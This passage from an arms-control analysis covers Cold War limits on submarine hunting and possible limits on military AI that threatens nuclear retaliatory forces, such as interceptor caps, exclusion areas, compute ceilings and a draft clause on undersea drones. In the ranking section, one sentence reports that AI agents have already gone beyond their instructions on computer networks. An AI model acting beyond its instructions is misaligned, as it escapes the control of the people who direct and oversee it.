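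But American submarines usually followed others by listening, which gives the quarry nothing to hear. Soviet submarines were worse at listening and had quieter boats to follow, so they would probably have needed active sonar. The ban was easy to monitor, but it would have restricted the weaker hunter and barely touched the stronger one. (Garwin himself doubted that listening alone could keep track of a whole fleet reliably enough for a simultaneous attack.)

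Bernard Feld and Rathjens wanted to limit each side's attack submarines to some multiple of the other side's missile submarines. A navy with less than one attack submarine for each missile submarine couldn't follow them all, and Feld and Rathjens thought even two or three might be too few. McCue estimated that the United States would need about 455 attack submarines to follow 75 Soviet missile submarines by listening. He assumed three attack submarines for each missile submarine at sea and more than 300 others waiting outside Soviet ports. Hayes called McCue's figures "somewhat fanciful", partly because McCue left out the help that attack submarines would get from patrol aircraft and from SOSUS, the US Navy's network of listening devices on the seabed.

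Each side could have checked a cap on attack submarines by watching the other's shipyards, as under SALT I. The difficulty was choosing the ratio of attack submarines to the other side's missile submarines, and deciding which submarines to count. McCue proposed one attack submarine for every two missile submarines on the other side, phased in over 15 years.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
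| Nuclear-powered attack submarines in service | 79 | 52 |
| Nuclear-powered cruise-missile submarines in service | 0 | 47 |
| Allowed at twice the rival's missile submarines | 124 | 66 |
| Allowed at half the rival's missile submarines | 31 | 16 |

*Possible caps on attack submarines, calculated from the force figures in Hayes's thesis.*

The looser cap would have allowed the United States more attack submarines than it had. It would have forced the Soviet Union to scrap boats if its cruise-missile submarines counted, and Washington would have insisted on counting them because they also carried torpedoes. The tighter cap would have required the US Navy to give up more than half its attack submarines.

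Feld and Rathjens also suggested banning large fixed active sonars. Experimenters had built versions with several megawatts of power to search for submarines hundreds of kilometres away, but neither side had deployed one. A government could hardly have built one in secret, and every pulse would have revealed it. Garwin thought that such sonars would be expensive, exposed to attack and fairly easy to jam. Feld and Rathjens replied that these weaknesses mattered less than the fear the sonars would cause, since even one that worked badly might drive a rival to build more weapons.

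The fifth measure in Hayes's thesis was a ban on testing missile warheads that could survive hitting the sea and explode at depth. He thought it was the only measure that might make American submarines seem safer, although a government could disguise a test or do without one. The ban was also the easiest measure for the United States to accept, because the country had shown no interest in building such a warhead.

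### The US Navy's objections

The attack submarines, patrol aircraft and seabed sensors that could hunt missile submarines were also needed for other missions. In a European war, the US Navy planned to block the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain so that supplies could cross the Atlantic, and to protect its aircraft carriers from Soviet submarines armed with cruise missiles. Tritten (1988) argued in *Withholding & Attacking SSBNs*, a report for the Pentagon, that the Soviet side could more easily accept limits on anti-submarine technology because it could fight in Europe without crossing an ocean. A British defence minister had made much the same point to Parliament in December 1987, and added that limits on submarine operations would pose "great problems of verification" (Hansard 1987).

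Equal rules would also have had unequal effects because of where the two sides' submarines operated. The Soviet Navy already kept most of its missile submarines in bastions near home, since its newer missiles could reach North America from there. A sanctuary would have formally protected this practice while restricting the stronger American anti-submarine forces. Colin Gray argued more generally in *An Approach to Naval Arms Control* (1989) that a superior fleet is a means of defence for an island power, but that a continental power already dominant on land could use one to bid for world domination.

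American allies had their own worries. Johan Jorgen Holst, a Norwegian defence official, warned that closing the Barents Sea to Western anti-submarine forces might weaken Norway's place in NATO's surveillance system, and that Moscow might later use the closed area to support claims to resources on the continental shelf.

Tritten objected that sanctuaries would require the West to identify the areas where its missile submarines patrolled, which would help the Soviet Navy search for them. The United States could have avoided this by accepting a sanctuary and patrolling elsewhere, but it would then have gained no protection. Hayes explored a one-sided bargain he called "half a sanctuary". The United States would keep its hunters out of an area such as the Kara Sea, north of Russia, and continue to send its own missile submarines wherever it liked. In return, the Soviet Union would make a concession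 elsewhere, such as reducing the threat from its land-based missiles. Hayes doubted that Moscow would offer much, because its forces could probably defend those icy waters already.

Tritten expected that proving a violation might also require the United States to reveal secret sensors or intelligence methods, and that some officials would prefer to say nothing.

The US Navy intended to attack Soviet missile submarines. In January 1986 its chief, Admiral James Watkins, wrote that American forces would destroy them during a conventional war, which would shift the nuclear balance and make escalation less attractive to Moscow. Soviet attack submarines would have to stay home to defend the missile submarines, leaving fewer to raid Atlantic shipping. One writer for the Naval Submarine League called this an open and major change in American doctrine. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on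 Soviet SSBN Security*, concluded that only the bluntness was new, because official statements since 1970 had implied the same intention, despite some denials under President Jimmy Carter.

Tritten supported the strategy. Soviet writers had said openly that their country would attack Western missile submarines, and sinking one American submarine could destroy 192 warheads. He did not expect any government to start a nuclear war over submarines lost at sea.

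### Could a conventional war wear down nuclear forces?

Critics of the strategy thought this was how a nuclear war might start. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Attacking the Soviet Sea Based Deterrent* (1986), Stefanick pointed out that the US Navy would attack part of the Soviet nuclear deterrent at the start of a war that might otherwise stay small. Soviet leaders might respond by using nuclear weapons against American aircraft carriers or attack submarines. The US Navy also wanted to move its submarines forward quickly, possibly before any fighting, which would leave political leaders less time to settle the crisis. Stefanick asked how quickly a president could withdraw the submarines if they were doing more harm than good.

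He also answered the argument about protecting shipping. Soviet submarines had to travel more than 1,500 miles from their Arctic bases to reach the gap near Iceland, where NATO could wait for them. A barrier there would have been compatible with a sanctuary in the Barents Sea. This arrangement would have been harder in the Pacific, where the Soviet base at Petropavlovsk opened directly onto the ocean.

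A conventional war could also have weakened the Soviet deterrent unintentionally. Perse found official statements that American forces could not distinguish Soviet nuclear-powered attack submarines from missile submarines. A captain protecting a convoy would therefore sink any submarine he found, and some might carry missiles meant for retaliation. Garwin had proposed safe passage in wartime to prevent such losses.

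Brooks, an American ambassador who had commanded a submarine, answered the critics in 1993. He argued that submarines, unlike missiles in silos, would be lost one at a time over days or weeks, and that no single loss would be serious enough to justify a nuclear strike. He added that no prudent planner could assume an attack would catch even a large fraction of the fleet.

Brooks's argument is strong when the fleet is large and the hunt is slow. It is weaker for a country with four or five missile submarines, which could lose most of its force at sea in two or three encounters. It would fail if better tracking let a navy find many submarines at once, because the losses would no longer be gradual.

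### Why the idea failed

Soviet leaders promoted limits on submarine hunting more in public than in negotiations. In 1978, during the SALT II talks, the United States proposed a ban on testing submarine missiles on low, fast paths suited to surprise attack. The Soviet delegates said they might consider it as part of a package that included severe limits on anti-submarine warfare, but neither idea was adopted. In a speech at Murmansk in October 1987, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed restricting naval activity in northern waters, including anti-submarine patrols. Yet Brooks reports that Soviet negotiators made no serious attempt to restrict anti-submarine warfare in nine years of talks on START. He thinks they saw little need because most of their nuclear strength was on land.

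The United States usually refused to discuss limits on its navy. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, quotes the head of the US arms control agency saying that the country "cannot agree to any arms limitations or additional constraints on its naval activities". Carter had been more willing, and his diplomats discussed limits on the American and Soviet navies in the Indian Ocean. Those talks ended after the Soviet Union intervened in Ethiopia, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Zones of Peace*, a hostile account. By the early 1990s, naval talks seemed so unlikely that the Institute for Defense Analyses closed a study meant to prepare for them.

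The difficulty of verification explains this failure less well than the objectors suggested. Both sides could easily have checked a cap on attack submarines or a ban on large fixed sonars, yet these proposals got no further than sanctuaries did. A better explanation for the rejection of the cap is that it would have removed submarines that the US Navy also wanted for protecting convoys. The United States had no apparent plans for large fixed sonars, but Hayes still expected it to refuse a ban on them because one concession might lead to demands for limits on SOSUS and patrol aircraft.

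The most important cause was probably that the United States was much better at hunting submarines and believed its own were safe. A treaty would have required it to give up an advantage in return for protection it did not think it needed. Hayes judged each proposal largely by whether it would make *American* submarines seem safer, which leaves out the main benefit of a mutual limit, a less fearful rival. He acknowledged that each superpower had "a selfish interest in the other's peace of mind", but gave this little weight in his verdicts.

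Even so, the benefit of such a limit may have been modest. Less than a quarter of Soviet strategic warheads were at sea, compared with half of American ones. Moscow relied mainly on vulnerable land missiles, and a limit on hunting submarines would not have protected those.

Lacy suggested a bargain that might have compensated the stronger side. The Soviet Union had 260 to 280 attack submarines and the United States had 92. If both cut to 50 or 60, far fewer submarines would threaten American convoys and carriers, and fewer would hunt Soviet missile submarines. Soviet officials he spoke to in 1990 gave no sign of moving toward such a deal, and he expected strong resistance from both navies.

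### The Arctic proposal

*Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (Regehr, 2018) proposed a sanctuary in part of the Arctic, closed to attack submarines that might threaten Russian missile submarines, and a similar one for American missile submarines in or near US waters. The Canadian analyst Ron Purver had already discussed such sanctuaries in 1983 for the Barents Sea, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Gulf of Alaska, all close enough to shore for the country whose submarines were protected to patrol.

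Regehr also drew on a 2009 proposal by two physicists, Anatoli Diakov and Frank von Hippel. Under it, the United States would keep its attack submarines out of Russia's side of the Arctic and its missile submarines out of the North Atlantic, where they could strike Russia with little warning. Russia's northern missile submarines would stay in the Arctic, away from the American east coast. Unlike the Cold War sanctuaries, this plan offered the United States more warning time. But Russian submarines could already reach their targets from home waters, so Russia would have given up patrols it hardly needed.

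American policy was moving away from such limits. In March 2018 the US submarine command described its main role as holding an adversary's strategic assets at risk, including missile submarines on patrol. Regehr reports that planners have assumed five attack submarines are needed to track one missile submarine. Even with all 54 of the attack submarines it then had at sea, the United States could therefore have tracked only ten of Russia's roughly twelve missile submarines. He still thought the effort destabilising, because Russia might fear that American tracking would improve.

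No agreement followed. An agreement between only Washington and Moscow would also have left out Britain, which sent an attack submarine to the Arctic that same March. A rule covering only attack submarines would let a navy send uncrewed vessels instead, so an area limit today would also have to cover AI-guided drones.

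## Which limits on offensive military AI could be written?

Lamberth and Scharre judge the prospects of an arms control agreement by its desirability and its feasibility. Governments want a limit when they think a weapon's harm outweighs its military value. The harm may be cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians, or instability, such as a new incentive to strike first. A limit is feasible if governments can agree clearly on what it forbids, obey it without accidental violations, check each other's compliance, and succeed with few signatories. Accidental violations can lead to escalation. In August 1940, German bombers that had flown off course hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and mutual restraint in bombing cities ended.

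AI that threatens nuclear forces does well on some of these tests because it is destabilising and an agreement between two or three governments would cover much of the danger. But Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and the ability to disarm a nuclear rival would be among the most valuable a government could have. A limit probably has the best chance before anyone has that ability. States have banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed, and Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to give up a weapon that no military yet relies on.

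They consider a ban on all military AI unworkable because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and governments disagree about what counts as AI. They compare such a ban to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Those states instead restricted particular products of industry, and the success of these restrictions depended heavily on their wording. The rule against poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres was technically allowed. The ban on blinding lasers defines the weapons by their purpose rather than their power, and it has held so far.

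The purpose of an AI system is hard to see from outside, so Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments could also limit features a rival can observe, such as size, endurance and payload. Governments that feared swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, including those with no AI.

### Launch decisions and threats to a rival

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) found that most official discussion of AI and nuclear weapons has been about keeping a "human in the loop". Such a rule governs what a state does with its own weapons. It makes an accidental launch less likely, which gives the rival less to fear, but it does not protect anyone's submarines or command links. A president who alone can order a launch may still believe that the country's missiles will be lost unless they are launched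 immediately.

Rules on launch decisions can weaken crisis stability. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Russia's Poseidon torpedo would be an obvious candidate. But if Poseidon could survive an American first strike, it would increase the damage an attacker had to expect and so raise the first-strike ratio. A ban would remove a dangerous weapon but also make Russia less sure that it could retaliate. Moscow might accept the ban more readily if the same agreement limited the threats to its other forces.

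Both of these studies come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which has also examined those threats. Its *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that autonomy in conventional systems with counterforce potential may endanger second-strike forces, even if AI is kept out of nuclear weapons systems. The October 2025 report by Su and colleagues gives some examples. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. In May 2024 a report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for truck-mounted missiles because advances in anti-submarine warfare, including AI, might expose American submarines.

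In a March 2025 SIPRI paper, Su and colleagues recommend general principles backed by rules for particular systems. They suggest that nuclear-armed states first tell each other which uses of AI worry them most, then agree on red lines for command and delivery systems. National rules on missile defence and on underwater and space sensors could supplement these red lines. Su and colleagues warn that ceilings defined by a model's technical characteristics could soon be out of date.

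According to the October report, states probably would not accept outright bans on useful capabilities. It argues instead for rules on behaviour, modelled on the American–Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and of 1989 on dangerous military activities. Such rules would be easier to negotiate and could prevent collisions and misread manoeuvres. They would do less to reduce the fear of a disarming strike, because a drone that keeps the required distance from a submarine can still report the submarine's position.

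### Caps on AI-guided platforms

A cap on platforms limits how many drones, satellites or interceptors a state may own, whatever software runs on them. It directly changes the first-strike ratio because a government that decides to attack can use only the machines it has already built.

The effect is clearest with interceptors. In the earlier example, 800 warheads survive a first strike, and an attacker able to intercept 700 of them has a ratio of 0.37 instead of 0.87. At four interceptors per warhead, a cap of 400 interceptors would limit it to 100 interceptions, and the ratio would be about 0.85. The state would keep some protection against an accidental launch or a small attack, but would give up wider protection for its cities if deterrence failed. It could shift its effort to lasers, or to interceptors that it described as defences against shorter-range missiles. Better software would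 also weaken the cap. If improved guidance meant that each warhead took only one interceptor to stop, the same 400 could stop 400 warheads, and the ratio would fall to about 0.73.

Tracking satellites are a poorer candidate for limits. Halving their number would roughly double the time between passes over a mobile launcher, so the launcher could reach an area about four times as large before the next pass. But governments need satellites to warn of attacks and check treaties, and companies use them for mapping and weather forecasting. A military could also buy commercial images or improve the software that analyzes its existing images.

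Undersea drones would be easier to limit without affecting civilians, because far fewer people depend on them. Under such a limit, navies would lose a cheap way to guard harbours and cables, but they could still hunt submarines with crewed submarines, aircraft and seabed sensors.

### Bans on AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command

In September 2026 two participants in a long-running American–Chinese dialogue on AI and national security published proposals in the Brookings Institution's *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that one of them, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, argues that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Otherwise the victim might mistake an attack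 by a malfunctioning or hijacked system for a deliberate one.

Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes two red lines: AI should never decide by itself to use a state's own nuclear weapons, and it should never autonomously attack a rival's nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

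These rules restrict who may start an attack, but a human could still order the same attack, so the first-strike ratio would not change. In the earlier example, a cyber attack that stops 700 of 800 surviving warheads leaves the ratio at 0.15, whether a general or a program begins it. The benefit would be fewer false alarms. In that example, a 10 per cent chance of a false report raised the total chance of attack from 10 to 19 per cent. If the ban halved the chance of a false report, the total would fall to 14.5 per cent, just below the level at which striking first made sense. Small changes in the assumptions would reverse that result, so the ban would offer two frightened governments modest protection.

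Extending the ban to attacks that humans order would add little in war. A government that has decided to launch a nuclear first strike is very unlikely to keep a promise not to attack the enemy's command network. A ban on planting malicious code in that network during peacetime would be more useful, because an attacker who didn't already have access might need weeks to gain it.

The ban would restrict little legitimate activity. Cyber defences that automatically strike back at an intruder's servers might have to wait for approval, and intelligence agencies would have to keep their autonomous tools away from certain networks. But many substitutes for the banned attacks would remain, and some are already in use. Su and colleagues report that Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos missiles with AI-based guidance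 at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A rule about AI-initiated attacks would not have covered India's strike, because people launched it.

Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, because one side's automated defence might look like an attack to the other. The Straits Times quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts the value of the existing military hotline. Chinese officials refused to answer it when an alleged spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, and she writes that Beijing may need days to decide how to respond.

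The Arms Control Association has urged automated "firebreaks", which could help with this problem of speed. A firebreak would stop a chain of machine responses until a person had reviewed it. It would work without contact between the two governments, and each state could install its own without waiting for an agreement. But a firebreak may also delay a real defence, so commanders would be tempted to switch it off in a crisis.

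### Exclusion areas around missile submarines

An exclusion area would revive the Cold War idea of a sanctuary for missile submarines, closed to both crewed and uncrewed submarine hunters. If all the submarines carrying the 800 surviving warheads stayed inside and all the hunters stayed out, the ratio would be 0.87.

An exclusion area, like the ban on cyber attacks, is a rule on use, and a government determined to go to war could break it. But tracking submarines takes preparation. A drone that moves at 9 kilometres an hour needs more than two days to travel 500 kilometres, so a state that obeyed the rule until the last moment would begin its search far from its targets. That delay would give a government that feared an attack in the next hour one less reason to fire.

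Navies would lose more under this limit than under the ban on AI-initiated attacks. They could no longer threaten missile submarines in those waters during a conventional war, which American planners have long intended to do, and they would have to find other ways to watch over nearby cables and allied coasts. They could still listen from outside with long-range sonar or search with satellites. The protection would also favour Russia and China, whose submarines stay near home.

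### Limits on compute and notice of training runs

A ceiling on compute would limit how many chips a state's military researchers could use or how large a model they could train. Lamberth and Scharre consider chips a good target for regulation because they are physical objects whose supply chain has a few bottlenecks. When they wrote in 2023, companies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment.

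A ceiling on computing power would not change the first-strike ratio at first, because existing sensors and missiles would work as before. Its benefit would come later, if it slowed research that might make submarines easier to find or interceptors cheaper to build. It might have little effect on some of the most worrying uses. A program that recognises submarines by sound, for example, probably needs good recordings more than a giant data centre.

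The ceiling would also weaken with time. Lamberth and Scharre cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a model that needs 16 times the permitted compute today would fit under the ceiling in three years. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a ceiling on training does little once a model has leaked or its developer has released it. Su and colleagues report that China's armed forces built an intelligence analysis tool by adapting a language model that the American company Meta had made public.

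This last case also shows that the main substitute is civilian AI. If a ceiling covered only military research, the work would move to companies and universities. Extending the ceiling to everyone would do considerable harm for an uncertain gain, because it would hold back medicine, commerce and defensive software in order to slow a few weapons programmes.

Lamberth and Scharre call for export controls rather than a reciprocal ceiling. The controls would constrain China's production of advanced chips and keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. They might slow the spread of dangerous models, but they would also widen the gap between the United States and China. If the leading state used its advantage to track the other's missiles, the weaker state would have more reason to fear a first strike.

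They also want American companies to report large training runs to American regulators. In a reciprocal version, each government would notify the other before starting a run above a certain size, giving its dates, scale and perhaps purpose. This would not forbid any runs or change the ratio. Notice of a missile test is useful because radar operators could mistake the test for an attack, but nobody is likely to mistake a training run for one. The size of a run also reveals little about whether the model will be used for military purposes, such as searching for submarines.

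Notice of large training runs could still reduce surprise about a rival's overall progress without restricting legitimate research. But it would mean giving up some secrecy, and a government that feared its rival's next model would learn when to sabotage it. Developers could also avoid giving notice by splitting a project into smaller runs or adapting an existing model.

### A draft clause on undersea drones

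A clause on long-endurance undersea drones could combine a cap with exclusion areas. The figures in this draft are illustrative.

> 1. A long-endurance undersea drone is any uncrewed vehicle that can operate under water and displaces more than five tonnes when submerged.
> 2. Every such vehicle under a party's jurisdiction or control counts, whatever its software, sensors, payload or owner.
> 3. A vehicle counts from the day it leaves its assembly hall until its owner destroys it by an agreed procedure.
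> 4. Neither party may have more than 20 such vehicles.
> 5. Each party may declare two areas of sea, of an agreed maximum size and clear of main shipping lanes. Neither party may operate such a vehicle in any declared area.

The draft counts hulls of a certain size. Size is a rough substitute for endurance, because a larger hull holds more fuel or batteries, and Lamberth and Scharre's preference for observable features supports using it. A definition based on range would be more exact but less stable, since better battery-management software could suddenly put a whole class of drones over the threshold. The draft does not cover the small gliders that oceanographers leave at sea for months. These are too slow to follow a submarine, though many of them together could listen for one.

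Paragraph 5 bars the owner's large drones as well as the rival's, so any large drone in the area is a breach. This keeps the rule simple, but it also stops the owner from using large drones to guard its submarines there. According to Su and colleagues, China is thought to be pursuing an "Underwater Great Wall" that would use uncrewed craft at chokepoints. The clause would keep the larger craft out of China's own declared waters.

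Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea with 80 warheads each, and none of its other weapons would survive a first strike. Following one submarine takes five drones, because some are always in transit or under repair. The attacker has a 0.9 chance of sinking any submarine its drones are following and no chance of sinking the others. As before, the side struck first loses 0.63.

| Situation | Submarines followed | First-strike ratio |
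|---|---|---|
| No limit, 50 drones | 10 | 0.12 |
| Ceiling of 20 drones | 4 | 0.63 |
| Ceiling of 20, all submarines inside declared areas | 0 | 0.87 |
| Ceiling of 20, software update cuts the need to two drones per submarine | 10 | 0.12 |
| Ceiling of 20, plus 30 exempt civilian drones | 10 | 0.12 |

*How the draft clause would change the ratio (illustrative). The last two rows assume that the submarines are outside the declared areas or that the attacker ignores the areas.*

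A software update does not change the number of hulls. But if better software lets two drones do the work of five, the 20 permitted drones can follow all ten submarines, and the ceiling no longer serves its purpose even though no one has breached it. Even with that software, a ceiling of four would keep the ratio at about 0.76, but four drones would be of little use for anything else. Negotiators would have to set the ceiling well below the number that hunting requires today and review it every few years.

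A six-tonne civilian survey drone mapping a cable route for a telephone company would count towards the limit of 20, because a navy could load hunting software onto it before a war. Exempting 30 such drones would defeat the clause. The company could use a smaller vehicle launched from a ship instead. The draft does not cover drones owned by a firm in a third country, which a party could charter at short notice.

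The clause allows a navy to use all 20 drones to protect a convoy of supply ships, provided that they stay outside the declared areas. The navy does not have to prove what the drones are for, because the ceiling is based on the assumption that all of them might hunt missile submarines. If it needs more escorts, it has to use crewed ships and aircraft. A wartime exception would be a mistake, since it would allow extra drones just when the other side feared them most.

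The clause alone would still let crewed attack submarines enter the declared areas. The United States already has a large fleet of these, which might be enough against a small number of Russian or Chinese boats. A treaty that relied on the 0.87 in the table would have to close the areas to crewed hunters too.

### Which limits would help most

If both sides complied, the five limits would probably rank as follows by their expected benefit to crisis stability.

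1. Caps on platforms, above all on interceptors.
2. Bans on AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command systems.
3. Exclusion areas around missile submarines.
4. Ceilings on compute.
5. Advance notice of large training runs.

Caps come first because they still restrain a government after it has decided to attack. A cap on interceptors also protects retaliation by any surviving missile, whether it is launched from a submarine, a truck or a silo. It is still a forecast that AI will make mass interception cheap, but governments would accept a cap more easily before anyone has paid for the interceptors.

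A ban on AI-initiated attacks ranks second and exclusion areas third, but this order is less certain. Exclusion areas could raise the ratio a lot, while the ban would leave it unchanged. However, most published evidence suggests that submarines in the open ocean will stay hard to find, whereas AI agents have already gone beyond their instructions on computer networks. Exclusion areas might rank second for Russia or China, whose submarines are easier to follow near port, if they also kept out crewed submarine hunters.

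Compute ceilings rank low because they act slowly and have large drawbacks elsewhere. But caps and exclusion areas cover only the threats that negotiators have already identified, so compute ceilings could rank first if AI made military research ten times faster, as the OpenAI paper supposed for undersea sensing.

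## Why is a limit on AI harder to verify than a limit on submarines?

That ranking assumes compliance, but neither side would feel safer under a limit unless it could tell whether the other was keeping it. Verification means collecting evidence and judging from it whether a party is keeping an agreement. For missile submarines, satellite photographs of shipyards and bases supplied most of the evidence. Satellites can photograph much less of an AI system that finds submarines or mobile launchers.

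### A submarine and a targeting program

| | Missile submarine | AI targeting program |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | A large hull with rows of missile hatches | None of its own; it runs on computers that have many other uses |
| Place of production | A few large shipyards | Any site with suitable computers and data |
| Time to build | Years | Months, or less if engineers adapt an existing model |
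| Civilian counterpart | Small research and tourist craft | Commercial software that recognises images and sounds |
| Ease of copying | Each boat costs about as much as the last | Almost free |
| Ease of changing a fielded system | New missiles or machinery usually need work in port | A software update |

*How a missile submarine differs from the software of an AI targeting system.*

The longer a system takes to build, the more likely a rival is to notice it before it is finished. Suppose that a state gets one look a year at a rival's military projects, and each look has an even chance of spotting a forbidden one. If a submarine takes six years to build, the state gets six looks and has a 98 per cent chance of noticing it in time. If engineers can adapt an existing AI model in a month, the yearly look will probably fall in some other month, and the chance of noticing in time drops to about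 4 per cent.

A navy that hides one submarine from a count gains only that submarine, but a state that hides one copy of a program can install it on every suitable sensor it owns, so a limit on the number of copies would be pointless. Updates are also a problem, because an inspector's finding applies only to the version inspected. Even if an inspector correctly finds that a sonar program cannot recognise missile submarines, the owner could load another version the same evening.

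A satellite cannot count the warheads inside a submarine's missiles, but each missile can carry only a limited number. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much a targeting program could improve.

### Does AI have anything like a launch tube?

Launch tubes were good things to count because a submarine could not fire a long-range missile without one, they had no civilian use, and adding more took years. An equivalent for AI would be a visible object that a state needs for the dangerous capability and for little else.

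Compute is the usual candidate for a verifiable limit on AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that an outsider can measure it. They hypothesize that compute tracks particular dangers more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this.

Counting chips may not be enough to verify a limit on AI programs that find submarines. If a country had a million advanced chips and needed 500 of them to train a program to recognise submarines by sound, a rival whose count was off by 1 per cent could miss 10,000 chips, enough for 20 such projects. Under SALT I, which limited the Soviet Union to 950 submarine launch tubes, a 1 per cent error would have been nine or ten tubes, fewer than a typical missile submarine carried.

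Recordings of a rival's submarines are more closely tied to the danger, because a program for tracking submarines needs them and few other programs do. But the recordings are computer files, which satellites can't count.

The nearest equivalents to a launch tube are the machines that AI directs, such as undersea drones and missile interceptors. A navy cannot follow ten submarines at once without enough vehicles. Counting these machines is still less informative than counting launch tubes, because what each machine can do depends on its software.

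### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why some technologies are much harder to limit than others. Their first dimension is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the military version's appearance, production and deployment, and on how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. Military and civilian submarines are easy to tell apart. The research submarine Alvin can dive deeper than any missile submarine, but it needs a support ship, while a missile submarine crosses oceans alone.

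The second dimension is integration, which is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organisations. A cheap technology with many uses is highly integrated. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, the closer look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

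They examined 24 technologies. Some changed so much over time that they count as more than one case, which makes 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States agreed limits with few problems over information. | 16 cases, including warships, submarines and aircraft. States often agreed limits, and relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
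| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States agreed some limits, either narrow ones or ones with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones since 2006. States agreed almost no limits. |

*Vaynman and Volpe's 29 cases.*

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify once the missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from open pads at well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments signed SALT I. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the rockets themselves rather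 than to better satellites.

Between 1978 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, so the Soviet Union wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that giving Soviet inspectors access to American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk" to secret information.

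The pattern supports the theory, but it rests on only five cases, which Vaynman and Volpe classified themselves. Some technologies may have gone without limits because no government much wanted to limit them. To avoid counting such cases as support for their theory, they excluded components such as semiconductors, but they kept motor vehicles, which raise the same doubt. The anti-satellite talks are better evidence because both governments kept returning to the negotiations and running into the same problem.

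Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. That forecast fits some parts of an AI system better than others.

A large chip cluster is easy to find, but a rival could check its size much more easily than its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) still considers compute the most promising place to separate civilian from military AI, because data and algorithms are even more ambiguous, but he acknowledges that the same chips could model the climate or simulate a military campaign.

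Limits on drones, once easy to verify, became hard to verify as civilian drones spread and many came to look like military ones. Early armed drones such as the Predator needed forward bases and special data links, and civilian drones hardly existed. The United States issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006 and had issued more than 1.1 million by 2019. In 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of larger drones, but by 2012 the rules covered only 7 per cent of drone systems.

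Undersea drones seem to be at an earlier stage than aerial ones. Vaynman and Volpe group small undersea drones with torpedoes, which they consider easy to distinguish from research vehicles because a torpedo has a smooth hull and many research vehicles carry external sensors and robotic arms. But a drone built to follow submarines would carry sensors too, so its purpose might not be clear from its hull. A limit that counted every large undersea drone would disrupt little civilian work today, but it may disrupt more if the market for these drones grows as the aerial market did.

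A trained model is the hardest of the three to verify. Hickey notes that foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, could serve military purposes as well as civilian ones. A medical model could help sort the wounded on a battlefield, and a customer-service model could analyse intelligence. Developers can also retrain a model after releasing it. Even an inspector with complete access to such a model might not learn what its owner intended to do with it. A specialised program trained on submarine recordings would be much easier to identify, but only if its owner let an inspector examine it.

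### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why an owner might refuse inspection even if it was obeying the agreement. They argue that any deal must let the monitoring state see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it gains a military advantage over the state it is monitoring. For some weapons, no level of access meets both requirements.

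Their formal model shows how this happens. Let q be the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and d the chance that the other side detects a round that fails. Let k be the cost of the round, and G what the cheater gains if it succeeds. S is what the two sides save by keeping the deal instead of fighting or racing to arm. The monitoring state can offer some or all of S as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a discount for future benefits, an arrangement without inspections can hold only if

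[q + d(1 − q)] × S ≥ qG − k.

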